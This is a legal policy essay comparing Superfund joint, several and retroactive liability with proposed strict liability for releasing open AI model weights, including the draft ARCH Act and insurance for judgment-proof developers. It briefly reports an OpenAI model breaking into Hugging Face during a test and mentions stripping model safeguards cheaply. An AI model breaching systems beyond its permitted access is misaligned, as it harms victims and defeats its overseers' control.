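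Joint and several liability matters most when a polluter cannot pay. Suppose a clean-up costs $30 million and four companies sent waste to the site. Company A sent 40% of it, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. A is bankrupt and uninsured. The table assumes that volume is a fair measure of blame and that, under joint and several liability, a judge divides A's share among the others in proportion to their own.

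| Who pays | Share of waste | Each owes only its share | Joint and several liability, after contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bankrupt) | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| B | 30% | $9 million | $15 million |
| C | 20% | $6 million | $10 million |
| D | 10% | $3 million | $5 million |
| Government | none | $12 million | $0 |

EPA could reach the result in the last column by collecting the whole $30 million from D and leaving D to recover $25 million from B and C. If B were bankrupt too, D's final bill would double to $10 million. Judge Widener, dissenting in part in the Monsanto case, worried about a company in D's position. He feared that a small firm that had left a few gallons of fairly harmless liquid might be the easiest defendant to collect from, and could be ruined while it waited for the others to pay. He wanted the court that found the parties liable to divide the cost at once. The majority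 shared his concern but left the timing to the trial judge.

### Acts that were lawful at the time

NEPACCO dumped its drums nine years before Congress passed CERCLA. It sold its assets in 1974, paid its debts and distributed the rest to its shareholders. The trial court still held the company, two of its officers and the plant supervisor jointly and severally liable, and the Eighth Circuit ruled that the Constitution allowed Congress to impose this liability retroactively. But Syntex, whose predecessor had leased NEPACCO its plant, bore much of the burden. It settled by paying $100,000 and agreeing to dig up the drums and store them safely.

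CERCLA doesn't expressly say that it applies to past conduct, but in the Olin case the Eleventh Circuit inferred from other parts of the statute that it does. Congress had required former owners of waste sites to report them within 180 days of the law taking effect, or lose their defences. That penalty would have been pointless if former owners weren't liable. When Olin was decided, 22 other federal courts had already considered the question, and none had refused to apply CERCLA to earlier conduct.

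The usual constitutional objection is that it is unfair to punish a company for something that was legal. The Fourth Circuit answered that CERCLA makes those who saved money through cheap disposal repay the cost of dealing with the foreseeable results, which is not punishment. This answer is weaker for a company whose shares have changed hands many times, since today's shareholders may never have benefited from the savings. After the Supreme Court struck down a law in 1998 that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care, some lawyers argued that CERCLA's retroactive liability was also unconstitutional, but lower courts have continued to enforce it.

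### The limits set in 2009

*Burlington Northern* (2009) concerned Brown & Bryant, a business that sold farm chemicals in Arvin, California. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the business bought pesticide in bulk from Shell, and some spilled during deliveries. Two railways owned a small part of the land where the business operated. Brown & Bryant was insolvent by 1989, and by 1998 the federal and state governments had spent more than $8 million on the site.

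The governments claimed that Shell was an arranger because it knew about the spills and kept delivering. The Court disagreed, eight to one. It held that a company arranges for disposal only if it intends some of its product to be disposed of, and that knowing a buyer will spill some of a useful product isn't enough. Shell had also given its distributors safety manuals and offered discounts to those that improved their equipment. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Shell had stopped delivering in drums because bulk was cheaper, had specified the equipment for the transfers, and had arranged deliveries in which spills were inevitable.

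A developer that publishes a model's weights resembles Shell more than a factory that pays someone to remove its waste. It distributes something useful and knows that some people will misuse it. Under the majority's reasoning, that knowledge would not make it an arranger. Under Ginsburg's approach, the developer's control over how the product reaches users would matter, and a developer chooses whether to host the model itself or release the weights. Supporters of Superfund-style liability for AI would need a new statute that expressly covers suppliers of useful products, because CERCLA mostly leaves them out.

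The Court also let the railways pay for only part of the clean-up. The trial judge had based their share on three figures. They owned 19% of the site's area, their lease to Brown & Bryant covered 45% of its years in business, and the two main contaminants on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination across the site. The judge multiplied these to get about 6%, then added half as much again to allow for error, which made the railways' share 9%, or $720,000 of the $8 million in costs.

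Shell was not liable and Brown & Bryant was insolvent, so the governments had to bear almost all the rest. *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), a note by the law firm Goodwin, calls the decision a "stark shift" away from joint and several liability. The Court said it was applying the established rule, and the facts were unusually good for the railways because most of the pollution came from the far end of the site. But the calculation was rough, and by accepting it, the Court gave other defendants a reason to seek a similar reduction.

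### Money raised and sites cleaned

Superfund liability has worked well as a way to raise money. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* puts the total since 1980 at about $52.5 billion, made up of $44.2 billion in commitments to clean up sites and $8.3 billion in repayments for work EPA did itself. In fiscal year 2025, EPA obtained $714.3 million in new commitments and recovered $174.1 million of past costs. The largest settlement the report describes, for $151.1 million, concerned a New Jersey seawall and jetty built with lead-bearing slag and battery casings. Public bodies, including several federal agencies, were among those that settled, so not all of that money came from business.

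EPA has found it much easier to make companies clean up sites than to recover money it has already spent. By the end of fiscal 1993, it had spent $8.7 billion on the programme and had agreements to recover only $1.2 billion, according to GAO's *Superfund* (1994). In fiscal 1993 alone, companies agreed to clean-ups worth $910 million. GAO blamed the low recoveries partly on EPA's accounting, which left many overheads out of the bill.

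Clean-ups have been slow. At the end of fiscal 2025, the National Priorities List contained 1,343 sites, with 38 more proposed, and EPA had deleted 459, according to EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*. About a quarter of all the sites ever listed had come off after 45 years. During the year, EPA deleted one whole site, and contractors finished all the construction needed at one. The pace has since picked up a little. EPA (2026) announced in August that it was deleting six whole sites and parts of two others.

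The number of sites deleted from the list understates what the programme has done. A site can remain on the list for decades while pumps clean the groundwater, even though nobody nearby is still in danger. EPA counts 1,505 sites where human exposure to the contamination is under control. It also completed 195 shorter operations against urgent threats in fiscal 2025. Gómez attributes delays to technical complexity, newly discovered contaminants, shortages of money and staff, and a lack of responsible parties who can pay. Annual appropriations fell from about $2.6 billion in 1999 to $537 million in 2024, though revived taxes on oil and chemicals now make up part of the difference.

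A good deal of the private money has gone to legal costs. In a 1992 study of Superfund for the research institute RAND, Acton and Dixon estimated that insurers spent 88% of their outlays on legal and other transaction costs, much of it in disputes over whether their policies covered the pollution. The figure for very large industrial companies was 21%. These figures come from the programme's early years, when many parties were still arguing about who should pay and had hardly begun to clean up. Litigation had decreased by the time of GAO's *Superfund* (2009), but some cases still took many years. The Eighth Circuit decided one, over a chemical plant in Arkansas, after 26 years. The government spent a smaller share on overheads than the insurers did. GAO's 2008 report on funding, also titled *Superfund*, found that EPA had spent 77% of its Superfund money on clean-up from 1999 to 2007 and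 nearly all the rest on enforcement and administration.

### Whether the clean-ups were worth the cost

Economists have tried to measure the benefit of the clean-ups through house prices, which should rise near a cleaned site if people value living near one. Comparing prices before and after a clean-up could mislead, because EPA picks the worst sites, and their neighbourhoods may differ from others in many ways. *Does Hazardous Waste Matter* (Greenstone and Gallagher, 2005) uses the danger scores to avoid this problem. It compares the areas around the first 400 sites chosen for clean-up with those around 290 sites that narrowly missed qualifying. Sites just above and just below the cut-off should be similar apart from the clean-up.

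The estimated benefits were far below the average clean-up cost of $43 million. In the 2008 version of the study, Greenstone and Gallagher again found that clean-ups had a small effect on house prices, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Their data covered whole census tracts, which typically hold several thousand people, but a clean-up may matter only to those who live very close. *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values* (Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins, 2011) used confidential data on much smaller census blocks and found large but highly localised benefits. *Who Benefits from Hazardous Waste Cleanups* (Cassidy, Hill and Ma) found a similar pattern for clean-ups under a related law that covers more than 3,500 sites. Prices rose significantly close to the sites, mostly among the cheapest homes.

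The later results are more convincing about the immediate neighbours, since an average over a whole tract can hide an effect on a few streets. They don't show that every clean-up was worth its cost. House prices also don't reflect some benefits, such as the protection of people who don't know that a site threatens their water. All these studies concern the value of cleaning up, and a programme paid for entirely by taxpayers could have produced the same rise in prices. The studies therefore don't support making polluters liable in particular.

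### What retroactive liability can and cannot do

Retroactive liability cannot deter the original act, because a law passed in 1980 could not change what NEPACCO did with its drums in 1971. The Fourth Circuit acknowledged this in the Monsanto case when it said that repayment of clean-up costs was not meant as a "punitive deterrent". A company might behave better today if it expects Congress to pass another such law, but that effect depends on guesses about politics and is likely to be weak. Retroactive liability can still raise money from those who caused a problem or profited from it, and it can make the present owner of a leaking site stop the leak.

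CERCLA also applies to waste dumped after 1980, so it could deter later polluters. The evidence on whether strict liability deters pollution is mixed. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills in states with and without strict liability for hazardous waste. They found no uniform fall under strict liability, and some signs that small firms were responsible for more of the spills, as one would expect if large companies were handing their riskiest work to firms with few assets to lose. In a 1990 study, Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. That period ended just as CERCLA began, so the estimate suggests that liability in general can have this effect but doesn't measure the effect of CERCLA.

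A law passed in 2027 could likewise make Moonshot pay for harm done with Kimi K3, which it released in 2026. The law might raise money for victims if an American court could reach Moonshot's assets, but it would not have made the company more careful before the release. A government that wants developers to take more care has to announce the rule before they release the weights. A retroactive law also raises no money from a developer that has already liquidated its assets, as NEPACCO had by 1974.

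### What the scheme relies on

Superfund depends on a fixed site. Inspectors can return to the same four acres, fence them off and sample the soil, and the land always has an owner they can look up. The government also needs to link each defendant to the site. At the dump in South Carolina, the contractor who removed the drums logged their labels, and EPA later found more drums with the three manufacturers' markings. The court could be less strict about proof of whose chemicals had leaked because there was no doubt that each manufacturer had sent some there.

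A cyberattack may leave nothing that links it to a particular model. A host's download records would show who downloaded a copy from it, but not what anyone did with that copy or who received copies privately. Joint and several liability would help the victims only after they had identified the model. If a statute made the model's developer a responsible party, they could then collect all their damages from the developer and leave it to seek contribution from the modifier who removed the safeguards and the host that distributed the modified model.

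The scheme also works best when a clean-up can be finished, because the parties can then total the cost and argue about how to divide it. Even chemical clean-ups can't always be finished. NEPACCO's drums went into a concrete bunker on the farm, where someone would have to keep testing and monitoring them. After a cyberattack using a released model, a hospital can restore its systems and total the cost, and a law could make the developer repay it. But the weights would still be in circulation, and someone could use them to attack the same hospital again.

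## Proposals for strict liability that lasts after release

Strict liability can make a developer more careful if lawmakers announce it before the release. A developer that knew it would have to pay for the hospital's losses, no matter how careful it had been, would need to weigh them before publishing the weights. Liability in general has support in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, though experts doubt that American law covers AI agents that go wrong on their own. Congress is drafting bills, and campaigners have written a bill for state legislatures that expressly addresses open weights. Most of these proposals build on an old category of tort law, the abnormally dangerous activity.

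### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

Blasting with dynamite is the textbook example. A contractor can follow every rule and still send rock through a neighbour's roof, so the contractor pays without anyone having to show carelessness. Judges decide which other activities belong in the category. Many use the six factors in section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts:

- how high the risk of harm is;
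- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Restatement (Third) replaces this list with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

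Releasing weights fits part of the older test well. Care cannot eliminate the risk, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The potential harm depends on the model. Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks, but a model that could shut down a power grid would be a much better candidate for strict liability. The location of the activity matters little when people can copy the file anywhere, and the value of open models counts against strict liability.

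The newer test is harder to meet, because nobody would use a released model to attack a hospital if everyone who handled it took reasonable care. Courts seldom extend the category to suppliers, for the reason Oregon's Supreme Court gave in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), which Ramakrishnan cites. The court rejected a strict liability claim against a gun maker because the danger has to be inherent in the activity itself.

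However, a crime doesn't always defeat strict liability. In 1973 thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable. Because those companies had kept the explosives in their own storage, the ruling fits a laboratory whose secret weights are stolen better than one that publishes its weights. This is an odd result, since publication spreads the danger further.

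Common usage is also a problem. The commentary to the Third Restatement treats electric wires and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings. Judges could see AI models the same way, even though few companies can train a powerful one. Ramakrishnan expects that as more developers build models with dangerous abilities, courts will find it harder to call the activity uncommon.

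Without a statute, most courts would probably refuse to treat open release as an abnormally dangerous activity. Even Weil accepts that adding software development to this category would significantly extend current law, but thinks the extension fits the category's purpose.

### The case for strict liability

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners pay for injuries even if they took precautions. Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027, pairs strict liability with punitive damages. The economic argument is that a developer gains from a release while strangers bear much of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) regards this as the core policy problem, which liability addresses directly. Regulators have to agree in advance on how dangerous a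 model is and what precautions it needs. In a reply to a critic of state liability laws, the legal research institute LawAI argues that liability can work despite disagreement on these questions, because a company pays little if it is right about its model's safety and pays for the damage if it is wrong.

Another advantage of strict liability is that it would make the developer of an open model bear the risk of dangers that no one expected at release. In a negligence case, the jury judges the release by what the developer could have known at the time. But people go on improving an open model for years, by training it further or connecting it to better tools, and it may become more dangerous than anyone expected. The developer has to consider that risk before release because it cannot withdraw the model later.

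Weil also wants to use lawsuits over smaller disasters to deter much larger ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), this is presented as a change to tort law for "nearly catastrophic" harms. No company could pay for a true catastrophe, so ordinary damages give it too little reason to prevent one. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in cases where the company can pay. Suppose a release has a one in ten chance of causing harm that the developer can afford, and a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could collect. The uncollectable harm has an expected cost of $100 million. The developer would face the affordable lawsuit only one time in ten, so the court would have to add $1 billion to the award to make the developer bear that cost. A jury would need these probabilities to calculate the award, and experts disagree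 about them enormously, so punitive damages of this kind lose the advantage that LawAI claims for liability.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, reached a similar position after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible and that the test led to at least four breaches. ("Ultrahazardous" is another word for abnormally dangerous.) Under strict liability, jurors wouldn't need to understand the latest research to decide what reasonable care required. Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and damage to property, not stolen data or lost money, and that a court would have to extend it.

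Porcaro suggests holding the company that hosts a model and the model's user jointly and severally liable. The rule suits that incident, in which OpenAI was both, but it works poorly for open weights. If criminals rented Kimi K3 from a company that sells access to it, that company would pay and Moonshot might not. If the criminals ran it on their own machines, victims could collect only from them.

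### Useful tools and benefits to others

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and empties it, and another that makes e-mail so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, they would have to pay in both cases, a result Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject. The same rule could make a developer pay when a university carelessly retrains the developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. A general-purpose model has such varied possible uses that its developer cannot foresee them all or easily insure against them. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) likewise criticises the usual argument for strict liability because it neglects insurance.

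The more general objection is that strict liability gives a developer poor incentives, because it bears all the harm its model causes while other people enjoy many of the benefits. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge held that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, it ought to be suppressed. Ramakrishnan replies that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. Weil would use subsidies to reward AI development that benefits others. But a subsidy for AI in general wouldn't change the developer's decision about a particular ability. If a piece of code could help either a defender or an attacker, even a heavily subsidised company would have reason to make its model refuse to write it.

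This objection is stronger for open weights in one respect. A developer that gives its model away collects almost nothing from the farmers, broadcasters and researchers who use it, so its own gains may be tiny compared with the public's. It also can't give defenders an ability while refusing it to attackers, so its main choices are to leave the ability out or keep the model closed.

Some supporters would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. Running a long cyberattack without human help might count, but it is unclear whether finding flaws in sophisticated or simple code would. The reason to treat these abilities differently is that some pose more risk and need a better justification, but negligence law already weighs risk against justification. If equally capable models were already widely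 available, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers, and holding its developer strictly liable would have little appeal.

The economist Joshua Gans has modelled a market in which AI companies sell the same service to ordinary users, attackers and defenders. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), liability can benefit society by raising the price, which reduces the effort that attackers and defenders spend against each other. But compensating victims also weakens defence and raises attackers' profits. A developer that gives its weights away doesn't charge a price, so liability would mostly affect whether it released the model. Victims who expected compensation might still neglect their defences, which matters when most attacks exploit familiar weaknesses.

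Ramakrishnan argues persuasively against a strict liability rule that covers every kind of harm. The objections are weaker against a law confined to catastrophes, where the losses are large enough to justify discouraging some useful releases. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) roughly agrees. It rejects general strict liability but supports tailored statutes for catastrophic harm.

### What the ARCH Act would cover

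The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) in July 2026 as a draft bill for state legislators to adopt. The bill declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous, which removes arguments about whether these activities are in common usage and about who misused the model. It also bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

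Strict liability would apply only to catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, property damage above $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months across a single developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. These thresholds exclude Ramakrishnan's stolen crypto wallet, but not the case of a novice who learns coding from the same model and later shuts down a power grid. The developer's best defence there would be that teaching someone to code is too remote a cause.

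The bill covers frontier developers, defined partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The figure is in brackets so that legislators can change it. A summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the models covered as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill applies the threshold to the company. A company is covered if it has carried out a training run that large and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, which the bill defines by what the model can do. The law would therefore cover a company's smaller models if they were dangerous enough and the company had done one run that large, but it would not cover an equally dangerous model from a company that had never done such a run.

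The threshold could exclude some open models. Engineers often estimate the number of operations in training by multiplying six by the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of training tokens. Many large open models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A model that used 50 billion weights per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Victims suing Moonshot would have to prove how much computing it had used, and the bill doesn't require companies to disclose that.

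If several frontier developers contributed to the model, the bill makes everyone in this "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of the original model, those who retrained it, and any frontier developer whose release of weights made the harmful deployment possible. A developer that pays can seek contribution from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. A person is excluded from the chain only if their part was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause, so many arguments about remoteness would go to a jury.

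### Two readings of the open-weight clause

Section 5(b) makes a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, without proof that the harm was foreseeable. The only time limit is the general deadline for lawsuits, six years after a victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it. Developers that release weights are in the chain of development, so 5(b) appears to cover them fully.

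Section 5(d) makes a frontier developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or from any model derived from it, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The bill doesn't specify whether this replaces the general rule in 5(b) for open releases or adds to it. Replacing it would give open developers two limits that closed developers don't get, while adding to it would mean that 5(b) still applies after the five years.

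Courts usually prefer a specific provision to a general one and avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. If 5(b) applied to open models indefinitely, the five-year limit would have almost no effect except on derivative models too specialised to count as frontier models, which 5(d) also covers. The institute's summary also describes the liability as lasting five years. The five-year reading is therefore more likely, but nothing in the bill makes 5(d) the exclusive rule, and a judge could reasonably decide that 5(b) applies indefinitely. The section also applies to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines. Courts would probably treat it as another name for frontier models.

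If the first reading is right, publishing the weights reduces a developer's liability. A company that keeps its model private remains liable indefinitely for catastrophes nobody could have foreseen. The company can reduce this difference by retiring old models, but a bill intended to make developers cautious would still reward them for giving up control of their models.

The five-year limit is also a sharp cut-off. If a developer published weights on 1 March 2028 and attackers used them on 28 February 2033, the victims could normally sue until at least 2039. If the attack came a week later, they would have no strict liability claim under the first reading and would have to prove negligence. It is unclear how the rule would treat a series of attacks that causes $700 million of property damage just before the deadline and $700 million just after it. The damage passes $1 billion within twelve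 months only if both halves count.

### Modifiers and distilled models

A person who removes a model's safeguards would normally escape strict liability under the bill. Its definition of the chain mentions material fine-tuning, but everyone in the chain must be a frontier developer. Removing safety training can cost less than $200, so a modifier may use far fewer than the 10²⁶ operations needed to qualify. The bill also exempts hosts and other downstream parties unless they are frontier developers in the chain or share management with one. Victims could still sue a modifier for negligence if they could find the person.

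Distillation causes the opposite problem, because the bill may make companies liable even if they never released anything openly. The chain expressly includes the developer of a model from which another was distilled, and the bill does not require that this developer agreed to the distillation. The dispute over whether Moonshot copied an American model suggests how this could arise. If a court found that an open model had been distilled from a closed one, the closed model's developer could be jointly and severally liable for what criminals did with the open model, even if its terms of service had banned distillation.

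That developer could argue that its contribution was too remote, or that a model trained partly on another model's answers isn't "derived" from that model. Both arguments are about degree, and a jury might reject them. The right to contribution would help little if the company that did the copying was insolvent or out of reach abroad. The threat of liability might encourage closed developers to detect distillation sooner, but they can't prevent all of it. Legislators could avoid the problem by making developers liable for distilled models only if they had authorised the distillation.

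Because 5(d) applies only to developers that release weights, the closed developer wouldn't get the five-year limit either. In year six, it could be liable for a copy even though the company that made and published the copy no longer was. The table shows liability under the ARCH Act alone, assuming the harm was catastrophic and foreseeable.

| Party | Attack in year four | Attack in year six, if 5(d) replaces 5(b) | Attack in year six, if 5(d) adds to 5(b) |
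|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer that released the weights | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Modifier below the compute threshold | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Closed frontier developer whose model others distilled | Possibly liable | Possibly liable | Possibly liable |

### The $20 billion attack under the bill

Suppose a state had adopted the ARCH Act before the developer in the running example released its model, and the developer had passed the compute threshold. The attack came four years later, within the five-year limit. It probably caused more than $1 billion in property damage, and a serious enough disruption of critical infrastructure would qualify regardless of the dollar amount.

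Under strict liability, the victims would no longer have to prove that the release was careless or persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty, but they would still have to prove which model the attackers had used. The institute's summary justifies strict liability partly by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held in a developer's laboratory. For an open model, the missing evidence is often on the attacker's computer, and strict liability does not help victims obtain it.

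The bill also leaves open how much the developer would owe. The $3 billion of injuries and property damage should be recoverable. The other $17 billion, more than three times the developer's $5 billion, is lost business, and it is unclear whether this counts because the bill never defines "harm". Victims would point out that the developer is liable for "all" catastrophic harm and that the bill is meant to protect economic welfare. The developer would answer that the bill adopts the common law's category of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers physical harm, and that a shop's lost sales are a consequence of the disruption rather than a cause of it. Adding a sentence on economic loss to the bill would settle the question.

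The developer could seek contribution toward damages only from other frontier developers in the chain, and the Act would void any licence term requiring a business user to reimburse it. The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties, normally capped at $5 million per violation but uncapped if the attack disrupted critical infrastructure.

### Weights already published

The ARCH Act would take effect 90 days after enactment, and it doesn't mention models released earlier. Unless Congress has clearly instructed otherwise, American courts presume that a new law doesn't increase liability for past conduct or attach new duties to completed transactions. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), in which a woman had sued over sexual harassment at work. While her appeal was pending, Congress changed the law to allow damages, but the Court refused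 to apply the change to her case.

*Landgraf* concerns federal statutes, but states generally apply similar presumptions. The constitutions of Ohio and Texas expressly prohibit retroactive laws, though courts there allow some exceptions. Suppose a state passed the ARCH Act in 2027 and someone used Kimi K3 in an attack in 2030. The victims would argue that the law wasn't retroactive because it came before the attack. Moonshot would reply that its own conduct, publishing the weights, was complete in July 2026 and that it could do nothing afterwards to reduce the risk. Moonshot has the better argument under a bill that treats release as the dangerous activity and counts time from the release date. But if it kept distributing the weights after the law took effect, victims could treat that as new conduct.

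A legislature could overcome the presumption against retroactivity by stating that the law covers earlier releases. The Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws probably wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to punishment, not to laws that only compensate victims. Due process would also be fairly easy to satisfy. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including those who had left the industry before Congress acted. The companies had to show that the law was arbitrary and irrational, and they failed.

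The Court justified retroactive liability as a way to spread the cost to those who had profited from the miners' work. It hesitated to rely on deterrence or blame, since the companies might not have known of the danger and could no longer change what they had done. The Fourth Circuit upheld Superfund on similar grounds, because polluters had saved money by disposing of waste cheaply. This reasoning fits a company that published weights to win customers for a paid service, but it applies poorly to a university laboratory that may have made no money from the release.

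*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) shows how retroactive liability can go too far. Eastern had left coal mining in 1965. A 1992 law made it pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners, at a cost of perhaps $50 million to $100 million. Four justices called this an unconstitutional taking of property because the burden on a few companies was severe, unforeseeable and out of proportion to their part in the problem. Justice Kennedy thought the takings clause didn't apply but found a violation of due process. The four dissenters agreed with Kennedy about takings and would have upheld the law, so no single line of reasoning for the outcome had a majority. Lower courts have distinguished Superfund from this law largely because Superfund makes polluters pay for contamination connected to their own waste.

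A law covering models released in 2026 would reach back a year or two, compared with three decades in Eastern. Developers have also had ample warning, because the institute published its bill in the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3. A developer's best argument would be that the liability is disproportionate. Making it pay $20 billion for a free release, when criminals chose to cause the harm and somebody else removed the safeguards, looks more like Eastern's burden than a factory's share of a chemical clean-up.

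A clearly worded law requiring commercial developers to compensate victims of their recent releases would probably be upheld in most states. Punitive damages and uncapped penalties for past releases would be much riskier, because the Supreme Court warned in *Landgraf* that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question. Lawmakers therefore cannot rely on punitive damages, Weil's main tool against uninsurable catastrophes, for models already in circulation.

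## Insolvent developers and the use of bonds and insurance

A defendant that can't pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. The developer in the running example, worth $5 billion, would be judgment-proof against a claim for the full $20 billion. It would also have too little reason to be careful before the release, because any harm above $5 billion would cost it nothing extra.

### The judgment-proof problem

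The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in 1986. According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), he showed that people whose possible liability exceeds their assets take too few precautions and do dangerous things too often. For example, a driver with no savings may drive too fast and too much.

Ramakrishnan gives figures for an AI developer with $5 billion of assets whose model could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The risk is 2% if the company does nothing. A basic safety programme costing $10 million cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1%.

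The table adds the price of each programme to the expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the amount at stake. "Cover" means the total victims could be sure of collecting from the company's own assets and any insurance the law requires it to buy. The last three columns assume strict liability and premiums that match the company's actual risk.

| Safety programme | Total cost to society | Cost to company, $5 billion at stake | Cost to company, $20 billion of cover | Cost to company, $50 billion of cover |
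|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 million | $100 million | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Basic | $2,010 million | $60 million | $210 million | $510 million |
| Advanced | $1,050 million | $75 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| Comprehensive | $400 million | $205 million | $220 million | $250 million |

A company that can lose only its own $5 billion does best with the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. Choosing the basic programme saves the company $145 million and costs society an extra $1.61 billion.

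Compulsory cover changes the company's choice. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs another $40 million and cuts the risk by half a percentage point, so it pays once 0.5% of the cover exceeds $40 million, which happens when cover is above $8 billion. The comprehensive programme costs a further $150 million and cuts the risk by another 0.4 percentage points, so it becomes the best choice when cover is above $37.5 billion. Cover well below $200 billion can therefore lead the company to the right decision, although victims of a catastrophe would still lose most of their money.

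### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that near insolvency, negligence often gives a company better incentives than strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to pick the safer one, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care and owes nothing.

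A negligence rule also lets a developer's lawyers tell management that good testing offers some protection from ruin. Lawyers can't make that argument under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects more decisions would then pass to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risks.

The figures in the table only partly support this argument. If juries never made mistakes and accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company could spend $50 million on it and face no liability, which is better than the $60 million total for the basic programme. But a jury that weighed the same figures should demand the comprehensive programme, because spending another $150 million would avoid $800 million of expected harm. Complying would cost the company $200 million. A company with little to lose would instead go back to the basic programme and accept the small risk of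 bankruptcy, so a stricter standard of care can lead it to take less care.

Supporters of strict liability can also reply that compulsory insurance removes the cause of the problem, since the company then has more than its own assets at stake. Ramakrishnan prefers to supplement tort law with regulation before release. A regulator could require the comprehensive programme whatever the company is worth, but it would have to identify that programme first.

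### How companies respond to limited liability

Some companies limit what they could lose by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary, a separate company that they own. A parent company normally isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court limited the liability of parent companies under Superfund. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent is directly liable only if it manages or conducts operations specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. A parent that only takes an active part in the subsidiary's general business isn't liable unless a court has grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies.

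Lower courts had disagreed about this before 1998, so the ruling changed the law in some parts of the country but not others. Akey and Appel (2021) used that difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* to compare subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with other subsidiaries. Stronger protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. Emissions rose because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. Akey and Appel traced the increase to less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts.

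An AI company could likewise publish weights through a subsidiary that owns little besides the model. If courts followed *Bestfoods*, the parent would be exposed to liability when its own staff ran the safety tests or approved the release. That could discourage the parent from involving its best safety researchers in the decision.

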